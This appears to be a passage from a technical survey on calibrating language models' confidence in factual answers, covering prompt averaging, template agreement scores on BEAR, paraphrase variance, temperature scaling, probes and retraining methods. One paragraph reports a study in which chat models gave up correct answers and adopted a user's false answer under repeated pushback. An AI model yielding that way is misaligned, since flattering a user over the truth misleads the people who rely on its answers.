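The DirectX example shows why the logarithm matters. If the three prompts have equal weight, an ordinary average gives Microsoft 0.13 and Intel at least 0.15, because Intel's probability was so high for one prompt. But Intel was not among the top five answers to "[MASK] released the DirectX", so its log probability there was below −3.19. This puts its average log probability below −2.18, so Microsoft ranks higher with −2.07. When log probabilities are averaged, a very low probability for one prompt can almost rule out an answer. Jiang and colleagues found that, across the whole test, this method also gave better accuracy than ordinary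 averaging.

Some of the gain probably comes from template bias. Common answers dominate some relations, so Jiang and colleagues also calculated accuracy with every distinct answer counting equally. By that measure, BERT-base scored 22.8% with both its best single prompt and LAMA's template, and 26.6% with the weighted combination. Zhao and colleagues later rated 200 prompts from this collection and judged that only about 40% expressed the intended relation for at least some pairs of subject and object. For religion, the pattern "Y tirthankara X" received a weight of 0.19. A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the pattern is not a general paraphrase of "X's religion is Y".

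These experiments measured accuracy only, so they don't show whether the combined probabilities are better calibrated.

### Three scores from five templates

Kissling and colleagues turned agreement between templates into confidence scores. They used five templates per relation, three from BEAR and two they added with ChatGPT. Each template yields an answer and a confidence, which is the highest softmax value.

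The five answers first have to be reduced to one. In the main results, this is the answer from the least confident template. The first version of the study also tried a plurality vote, which picks the most frequent answer. The three scores are then

share agreeing = (number of templates that give the chosen answer) / 5

average confidence = (sum of those templates' confidences) / 5

entropy score = 1 − entropy over the answers

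In the average, a template that gives a different answer counts as zero. Suppose the five templates give these results for a person's place of death:

| Template | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Afghanistan | 0.90 |
| 2 | Afghanistan | 0.80 |
| 3 | Afghanistan | 0.70 |
| 4 | Iran | 0.60 |
| 5 | Pakistan | 0.50 |

A plurality vote gives Afghanistan, with a 0.60 share of templates agreeing and an average confidence of (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70)/5 = 0.48. The least confident template gives Pakistan, which has a share of 0.20 and an average confidence of 0.10. Template 1 alone gives Afghanistan with a confidence of 0.90.

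The entropy score does not depend on how many templates gave each answer. If the three countries have equal weight, the entropy is 1.58 bits and the score is −0.58, or −0.10 with natural logarithms. Because the score can be negative, it is not a probability, although it can still rank answers. Dividing the entropy by its maximum before subtracting it from 1 would keep the score between 0 and 1.

### What the scores did for masked models

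The table gives results for the answer from the least confident template, with two causal models for comparison. The first column of calibration errors (ACE) and the Brier scores for the margin come from a single template.

| Model | ACE, top value | ACE, average | Brier, margin | Brier, average | Brier, share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.454 | 0.218 | 0.276 | 0.205 | 0.338 |
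| BERT-large | 0.452 | 0.198 | 0.285 | 0.196 | 0.310 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.482 | 0.165 | 0.291 | 0.162 | 0.265 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.441 | 0.144 | 0.278 | 0.158 | 0.254 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.585 | 0.274 | 0.368 | 0.225 | 0.362 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.559 | 0.249 | 0.359 | 0.224 | 0.354 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.249 | 0.071 | 0.179 | 0.110 | 0.230 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.134 | 0.083 | 0.124 |

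Averaging cut the calibration error of every masked model by at least half. For ModernBERT-large, the newer masked model, the error fell from 0.400 to 0.116. But masked models remained worse calibrated than causal ones. After averaging, BERT-base's error was three times that of GPT-2 medium, which is about equally accurate.

The share of agreeing templates did much worse when used as the probability that an answer is correct. For BERT-base, it had a worse Brier score than the margin from a single template.

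Kissling and colleagues describe averaging as the best score for all models. But in their latest results, the entropy score has a lower calibration error than averaging for most of the masked models, though a worse Brier score. This is possible because calibration error doesn't measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. If 20 of 100 answers are right, a score of 0.2 for every answer has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Another score might give 0.9 to 20 of the answers, 14 of them right, and 0.2 to the other 80, six of them right. Its calibration error is 0.14, but its Brier score is better, at 0.12.

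The entropy score may be closer to the first case. Masked models get most BEAR questions wrong, so a score that is usually low will match their accuracy fairly well even if it is a poor guide to individual answers. Negative values may also hurt its Brier score. A wrong answer with a score of −0.58 adds a penalty of 0.34, while one with a score of zero adds none. Averaging is therefore the better choice for the Brier score, but not the best by every measure in the study.

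### More information or just smaller numbers

Averaging in a zero for each template that disagrees lowers the confidence in an answer, and the average can't exceed the highest value that any template gave. As with the margin, lower confidence alone can reduce an overconfident model's calibration error.

A simple alternative is to halve every confidence from a single template. Write a for the accuracy, B for the original Brier score and M for the average squared confidence. Expanding the squares gives

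Brier score after halving = (a + B)/2 − M/4

For BERT-base, a is 0.181 and B is 0.367. Its average confidence was about 0.635, so M is at least the square of that, 0.40. The Brier score after halving is therefore at most about 0.17, which is better than the 0.205 from averaging five templates, even though halving adds no information. By the same calculation, halving also beats averaging for BERT-large and both XLM-RoBERTa models. For the two RoBERTa models, the published figures aren't enough to tell which is better.

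Even after averaging, five of the six older masked models score worse than they would with a constant confidence equal to their accuracy. RoBERTa-large is the exception, scoring 0.158 against 0.166 for the constant. Its advantage would disappear if answers from the least confident template were right just 1.5 percentage points less often than the average answer.

That choice of answer also makes averaging look better. When templates disagree, the least confident one is likely to give a wrong answer, and averaging then assigns that answer a low confidence. This improves calibration, but someone who wanted the right answer would not choose the least confident template's answer, such as Pakistan in the example above. When a plurality vote chose the answer instead, averaging gave BERT-base a calibration error of 0.298, about the same as the 0.295 from the margin of a single template. The 0.298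 underestimates the error, because questions on which the vote failed counted as having no error.

Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is correct. In the first version of the study, requiring all five templates to agree, rather than only a plurality, raised the accuracy of the accepted answers by roughly 20 points for most models. BERT-base's Brier score also fell, from 0.244 to 0.114, but this is weaker evidence because every rejected question counts as zero error.

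Gemma 7B gives clearer evidence. It was already well calibrated on a single template, so lowering its confidence could not improve its Brier score much, yet averaging cut the score from 0.133 to 0.083. With a plurality vote, the score fell only to 0.114, so part of averaging's larger gain probably came from choosing answers that were easy to recognise as wrong. Rejecting voted answers whose average confidence was below 0.1 removed 10% of the questions and raised accuracy by 8 points, so almost all the rejected answers must have been wrong.

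These gains require more computation. For GPT-2, going from one template to five raised the number of token scores for the whole dataset from 2.6 million to 13.2 million. Masked models need even more computation because they score each token in a separate run.

### Wrong answers that survive rewording

Paraphrases can agree on a wrong answer because they all query the same model and may share a bias. If every template for religion favours "Christian", a Muslim whom the model has no information about can get "Christian" five times out of five. Averaging over the templates can't correct a bias they all share. Agreement would be strong evidence of correctness if each wording led to different mistakes, since five answers picked at random from six or seven options, as many as most BEAR relations offer, would seldom all be the same wrong one.

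BERT-base's Brier score, with the share of templates that agree used as the confidence, gives a rough idea of how often templates agree on a wrong answer. If about 18% of the chosen answers are right, a Brier score of 0.338 implies that wrong answers were chosen by about 2.6 to 3.2 of the five templates (root mean square). If the other four templates had chosen at random among six or seven options, the figure would be about 1.8. BERT-base's wrong answers therefore recur far more often than they would by chance.

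Template bias is only one possible reason that paraphrases agree on a wrong answer. A Swedish-sounding name, for example, stays in every paraphrase and can lead the model to the same guess each time. The model may also have learned a common falsehood and repeat it in every wording. If the paraphrases are similar, the few words they share may cause the same error in all of them.

Disagreement between paraphrases is therefore more informative about correctness than agreement. If five fair paraphrases of a question with one correct answer produce five different answers, at least four of those answers are wrong. If all five produce the same answer, it may be a fact, a good guess or the same mistake repeated.

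### Paraphrases and causal models

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether variation between paraphrases helps identify errors in causal models. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and drew 12 answers to each question. In one condition, all 12 came from the same wording. In another, two came from each of six paraphrases. Because the number of answers was the same, any gain came from the paraphrases.

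Their uncertainty measure turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and adds up the variance of the vectors in every dimension. The total splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a paraphrase + variance between paraphrases

If a model responds only to a question's meaning, its answers should have the same distribution for every paraphrase. The table gives the AUROC for the total variance. Cox and colleagues call this AUROC "calibration", although it measures ranking ability.

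| Model and questions | One wording | Six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

For GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2, an answer to a new paraphrase helped identify errors more than another answer to the same paraphrase did. New paraphrases made almost no difference for the base version of Llama 2. Its uncertainty on one wording already predicted errors better than the chat version's uncertainty across six wordings.

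Cox and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback made the chat model depend more on exact wording. Differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of its variance than of the base model's, although with six paraphrases the gap was only 0.7 points on TriviaQA and 1.2 on Natural Questions. Such training can't be the only source of wording sensitivity, because BERT is also sensitive to wording and was never trained on human feedback.

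The comparison suggests that paraphrases help most when a model is overconfident in its answer to a single wording. BERT is one such model, but a ranking test like this one would measure the benefit of agreement more directly than the calibration figures from BEAR do.

A model that answers a question correctly in different wordings can still give up that answer when a user disagrees. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) gave eight causal models 1,500 questions in two different wordings, and each model answered between 1.5% and 20.9% of them correctly in both. For each of these questions, a simulated user then contradicted the model up to four times, finally citing an authority. Every model adopted the user's false answer on more than half of these questions, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on 96%.

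## Training and fitting methods that correct the confidence

Averaging over five paraphrases brought BERT-base's confidence closer to its accuracy on BEAR, but halving its confidence, though an arbitrary correction, would have worked better. Someone with a set of answers marked right or wrong can calculate how far to lower the probabilities, or train a small classifier to recognise wrong answers. Other methods train the model itself further, some without any marked answers.

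### Temperature scaling

The simplest fitted correction has one adjustable number, the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

P(w) = exp(z(w) / T) / Σ exp(z(v) / T), with the sum running over every candidate v

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. Here is an invented example with three candidates for a birthplace.

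| Candidate | T = 0.5 | T = 1 (unchanged) | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Florence | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Naples | under 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Rome is the model's top answer at every temperature, so if the right answer is Florence, a higher temperature lowers the model's confidence in Rome but doesn't correct the mistake. One chooses the temperature T by trying different values on the marked answers and keeping the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss.

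A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability, so it would undo the double counting in pseudo-log-likelihood scores if those scores squared the probabilities exactly. Temperature scaling is therefore an obvious method to try on BEAR's fixed answer lists. It is riskier when the candidates are the whole vocabulary. If BERT gives its top word 0.9 and spreads 0.1 evenly over the other 29,999 words, a temperature of 2 cuts the top word to about 0.02, because taking the square root increases the tiny probabilities so much.

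Temperature scaling can change which of two questions the model answers more confidently, because its effect on the top probability depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose one question has two candidates at 0.60 and 0.40, and another has one at 0.70 and thirty at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.22, which reverses their order, whereas halving both would have preserved it.

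### BERT as a trained classifier

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested temperature scaling on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base classifiers trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), or which of four continuations is plausible (SWAG). They fitted each temperature on held-out examples from the same dataset, then applied the model and its temperature to a different dataset for the same kind of task. The table gives the expected calibration errors and the temperature that RoBERTa needed on each dataset.

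| Test data | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 1.16 |
| QQP | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 1.39 |
| SWAG | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 1.10 |
| MNLI (new data for SNLI's task) | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.015 | 1.25 |
| TwitterPPDB (for QQP's) | 0.085 | 0.072 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 2.79 |
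| HellaSWAG (for SWAG's) | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 2.77 |

On familiar data, temperature scaling more than halved errors that were already small. It hardly helped on HellaSWAG, because the temperature fitted on SWAG was only 1.10.

Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the classifier towards 0.9 for the right label and splits the other 0.1 among the wrong ones. Without temperature scaling, this cut RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSWAG to 0.021 but raised it on SWAG to 0.088. Smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, so it helps only where confidence is too high.

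Temperature scaling can also worsen a classifier's calibration. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021), it raised the calibration error on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, from 0.05 to 0.24. The researchers retrained their models after choosing the settings, so the temperature may not have suited the final models.

The good results may not carry over to cloze facts, because the classifiers had trained on labelled examples of their task and chose among two to four labels instead of 30,000 words. BERT's classifiers were also right 79% to 90% of the time on familiar data, whereas BERT-base gets 18% of the BEAR questions right.

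A single temperature can't suit every relation either. BERT-base is overconfident on average in BELIEF but underconfident on LAMA's questions about the languages people used, and a temperature above 1 would make that underconfidence worse. One could fit a separate temperature for each relation, like the per-relation thresholds, but each relation would then need its own marked answers. If a model answers 18% of a relation's questions correctly, a sample of 100 marked answers estimates that accuracy only to within about 7.5 percentage points either way.

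### Fitted corrections for question answering

Question answering is closer than classification to filling in missing facts in cloze sentences. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested ways to correct the confidence of T5, BART and GPT-2 on this task. Unlike BERT, all three generate their answers from left to right, although T5 and BART were trained to restore damaged text.

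Most of the experiments used UnifiedQA, a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 trained further on questions and answers. Its confidence in an option is that option's probability, rescaled over the listed options. The table gives calibration errors on multiple-choice questions. Each row after the second adds something to the model in the second row.

| Method | Main tests | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
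| UnifiedQA | 0.095 | 0.222 |
| Further training to separate right and wrong options | 0.057 | 0.144 |
| … with temperature | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| … with decision trees | 0.055 | 0.088 |
| … with paraphrased answers | 0.051 | 0.122 |
| … with Wikipedia text | 0.051 | 0.130 |
| … with temperature, paraphrases and Wikipedia text | 0.044 | 0.079 |

The further training raises the right option's score until it exceeds each wrong option's score by a set amount. Unlike a temperature, it can change which option the model chooses. For one biology question, it raised the right option, "photosynthesis", from 0.00 to 0.83. But overall accuracy stayed at about 77% on the main tests and 43% on the harder one.

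Besides the confidence, the decision trees could use the entropy over the options, the perplexity of the question, and the lengths of the question and answer. They still did worse than scaling with a single temperature on both tests.

These paraphrases reword the answers, unlike those used to average BERT's confidence over several prompts. For a question about someone who had practised for months, the model gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 and "dedicated" 0.94. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings keeps a right answer from losing just because it uses an unusual word. Summing helped on its own, but on the harder test the full combination of methods did no better than temperature alone.

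Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.35 on other multiple-choice datasets, but only 1.13 was needed for the main tests, so high confidences became too low. For HellaSWAG in Desai and Durrett's work, the temperature was too small, so a change of data can cause errors in either direction.

These figures are not comparable with those from BEAR. Jiang and colleagues calculate the calibration error over every option rather than only the chosen one, so each wrong option with a confidence near zero counts as well calibrated and lowers the overall error.

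### A helper that reads hidden states

BERT computes its probabilities for a blank from the vector at that position, but its other vectors may contain further evidence about whether a statement is true. In *Enhancing Fact Retrieval in PLMs through Truthfulness*, Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) trained a logistic-regression classifier, which they call a helper, to use this evidence, and left BERT unchanged. BERT first lists its most probable words for the blank. Their method then inserts each word in turn, runs BERT on the completed sentence, and passes the final-layer vector of the last token to the helper. The answer is the highest-ranked word whose sentence the helper classifies as true.

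The helper learned from labelled facts, from either a dataset that other researchers had used to find prompts (AutoPrompt) or WIKI-UNI, where every answer to a relation is equally common. True examples contained the right answer, while false ones contained a word from further down BERT's list of predictions.

| Training facts | Test | BERT-base before | BERT-base after | BERT-large before | BERT-large after |
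|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | LAMA | 29.3% | 39.0% | 31.4% | 40.0% |
| AutoPrompt | WIKI-UNI | 14.9% | 16.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| WIKI-UNI | LAMA | 29.3% | 34.2% | 31.4% | 36.3% |

The paper's reported improvement of "up to 33%" is the relative increase from 29.3% to 39.0%. In that case the training and test facts had similar answer frequencies (a correlation of 0.74), so the helper may partly have learned which answers are common. When the frequencies were unrelated, the gain was between 2 and 5 points. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because Youssef and colleagues report results for the best list length for each combination.

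They measured only accuracy. The helper's probability could serve as a confidence score, but its training prepares it poorly for that. With BERT, the false examples came from rank 21 or below, whereas a confidence score has to catch errors at rank 1. Those errors are harder to detect, because a plausible wrong answer such as Rome is harder to tell from Florence than an implausible word is.

### Probes when the wording or the data change

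Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested a similar classifier, called a probe, as a confidence score. They showed four causal models of 2 to 8 billion parameters a medical exam question with an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The probe learned from the models' hidden states on 400 facts in textbook prose. On new facts in the same style, its AUROC averaged 0.775.

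| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Patients' language, clinical notes or slang | 0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, another set of exam questions | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA the probe was barely better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the style of the training data made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not test it.

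Output entropy, averaged over the tokens of a generated reply, had an AUROC near 0.5 or below, which was 0.13 to 0.31 lower than the probe's. This comparison may be unfair to entropy. If the models were replying to the same yes-or-no question, a confident "no" would have the same low entropy as a confident "yes", so entropy could not show whether the given answer was right. Entropy at a factual blank is also a different quantity from average entropy over a reply.

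A stronger alternative was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It matched the probe on the two larger models, and its performance fell less when the wording changed (by 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the probe). It uses only output probabilities, so it needs no labelled facts.

The probe's raw scores had a calibration error of 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from score to probability, reduced this to 0.135. A more flexible stepwise curve reduced it only to 0.234, probably because about 100 statements were too few to fit it.

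### Teaching a model to answer "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token for "I don't know" to the vocabulary and continued training on ordinary text, without labelled facts. For BERT-base, the software hid one random token in each passage. When the model's top word matches the text, the loss is the usual one plus a penalty for any probability on the new token. Otherwise, the target is divided between the original word and the new token:

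share for "I don't know" = ½ · (1 − P(original word) / P(top word))

If the original word has a probability of 0.1 and the top word 0.5, the new token's share is 0.4 and the original word keeps 0.6.

This method was tested on masked language models answering cloze questions about facts, and was compared with using a threshold on the top probability. Recall here is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.

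| BERT-base | Google-RE precision / recall | T-REx precision / recall | SQuAD precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 23.0% / 23.0% | 59.8% / 59.8% | 9.5% / 9.5% |
| Threshold | 58.8% / 15.8% | 71.5% / 35.9% | 69.5% / 5.0% |
| "I don't know" token | 78.1% / 15.9% | 72.5% / 53.0% | 80.2% / 6.4% |

On Google-RE, both methods keep about the same number of right answers, but the new token cuts wrong answers from about 11% of all questions to 4.5%. On T-REx, precision is similar, and the new token keeps far more right answers. The training thus seems to make the model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

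The table shows only one threshold per dataset, though, so it doesn't compare whole risk-coverage curves. The 59.8% on T-REx is about twice the accuracy that other studies found for BERT-base, so the questions or the marking must have differed. Cohen and colleagues call this a calibration method, but they did not measure whether probabilities match accuracy.

The training still compares the model's prediction with the word in the text, whether or not that word is true. In the Dante example, the model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.6 and "Italy" 0.3. If the passage contains "Italy", the training moves a quarter of the target probability to "I don't know", although "Florence" is true. For the common falsehood that humans use ten percent of their brains, the prediction matches the text, so the training penalises "I don't know".

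The method failed on the two smallest causal models in the study, which have 70 and 160 million parameters. They lost much of their ability to predict text, apparently because the new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

### Training on blanks with one right answer

Probability and truth are mismatched partly because many blanks have several true completions. In *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) removed such blanks from further training. They matched Wikipedia passages to Wikidata and masked an object only if Wikidata listed no other object for that subject and relation. For example, they would mask "Steven Spielberg" as the director of *War Horse*, but not "War Horse" as a film he directed. The results below are for RoBERTa-base.

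| Further training | Accuracy, ParaRel | Consistency, ParaRel | Accuracy, WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 52.1% | 10.5% |
| Random tokens hidden | 43.4% | 58.8% | 14.2% |
| Any subject or object hidden | 43.9% | 60.5% | 15.0% |
| Only uniquely determined objects hidden | 45.3% | 64.7% | 16.3% |
| The same, with two extra tasks and more text | 49.4% | 67.1% | 19.4% |

Further training with random blanks accounts for about 4 of the 10 points gained on ParaRel. Choosing the blanks instead of using random ones affected consistency more than accuracy. With the full method, accuracy also rose from 33.1% to 40.4% on facts that the training passages did not cover.

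Li and colleagues did not measure calibration. Training on blanks with one right answer should in principle improve it, because any probability the model gives to other words then reflects doubt about the fact instead of the variety of true completions. But one of the extra training tasks could make calibration worse. It rewards the model for the probability it gives the right answer when the subject and relation are visible, minus the probability it gives that answer when they are hidden. Suppose that, given the visible text, the right answer is Florence 60% of the time and Rome 40%. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but this reward is highest when it gives Florence a probability of 1. The task therefore encourages overconfidence, and nobody has measured how much the cross-entropy loss limits this.

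### Calibrating facts

"Calibration" can also mean correcting a model's facts, as it does in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (Dong, Dai and colleagues, 2022). The paper counts a fact as false in T5 if the model gives the right object a lower probability after the correct relation than after contradictory ones, such as "is the parent class of" in place of "is the subclass of". Its method, CALINET, then adds a small set of parameters to the last layer and trains only those, on several paraphrases of each correct fact.

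Dong and colleagues' method lowered the share of facts that T5-base got wrong from 48.1% to 17.1% for a set of 100 facts, in tests with new paraphrases. With 5,000 facts, it still corrected more than 60%. The method corrects wrong answers, which temperature scaling can't do, but someone has to supply each correct fact. The study did not test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Editing facts could even harm calibration. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effect of Knowledge Editing Methods on Confidence Calibration* that editing directly changes the token probabilities a model learned in training, which may then no longer match the training text.

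### Evidence from the training text

Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2025), in *Estimating the Confidence of Language Model Generation using Training Data*, leave the model unchanged and search its training data for its answers. Combining this kind of search with the model's own scores improved the ranking on LAMA's Wikipedia facts. Yoshikawa's thesis shows which kinds of search helped.

The best single score on Google-RE is the probability of the predicted answer after a training sentence that names both the subject and that answer is added before the question. Using this score lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.813 to 0.758. For example, BERT correctly predicted that Shiva Boloorian was born in Tehran, and adding a sentence that stated this raised the answer by 2,767 places among 2,937 birthplaces. On T-REx, the same score did worse than top probability (0.621 against 0.580).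 One likely reason is that BERT tends to repeat a name that has just appeared in its input, so a sentence that mentions both names for some other reason also raises the confidence.

Searching by similarity of meaning worked poorly. For correct answers on T-REx, it found a sentence naming both the subject and the answer only 9% of the time, compared with 95% for exact text matching. It often returned similar statements about other subjects. For example, it matched a sentence about Paris with one saying that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

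### What each method requires

| Method | Labelled facts | Access needed | Retraining | Tested on masked-model cloze facts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | yes | all candidates' probabilities | no | – |
| Hidden-state helper | yes | hidden states | no | accuracy |
| "I don't know" token | no | the whole model | yes | precision and recall |
| Blanks with one answer | a fact database matched to text | the whole model | yes | accuracy and consistency |
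| CALINET | each corrected fact | the whole model | added parameters only | – |
| Training-text search | to set the weights | probabilities and training text | no | ranking |

Subtracting the subject-free score and averaging over paraphrases require only extra runs of the model. Hidden states are easy to get from BERT, whose weights are public, but not from a model available only through a company's service. The training text is often even harder to get.

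Temperature scaling needs the least computation, but these studies did not test it on the masked-model cloze facts where overconfidence is greatest. One could test this directly with BEAR by fitting a temperature on some relations, applying it to the others, and comparing the resulting Brier score with that of a constant confidence. One could also use the same marked answers to fit a curve that turns the training-text score into a probability.
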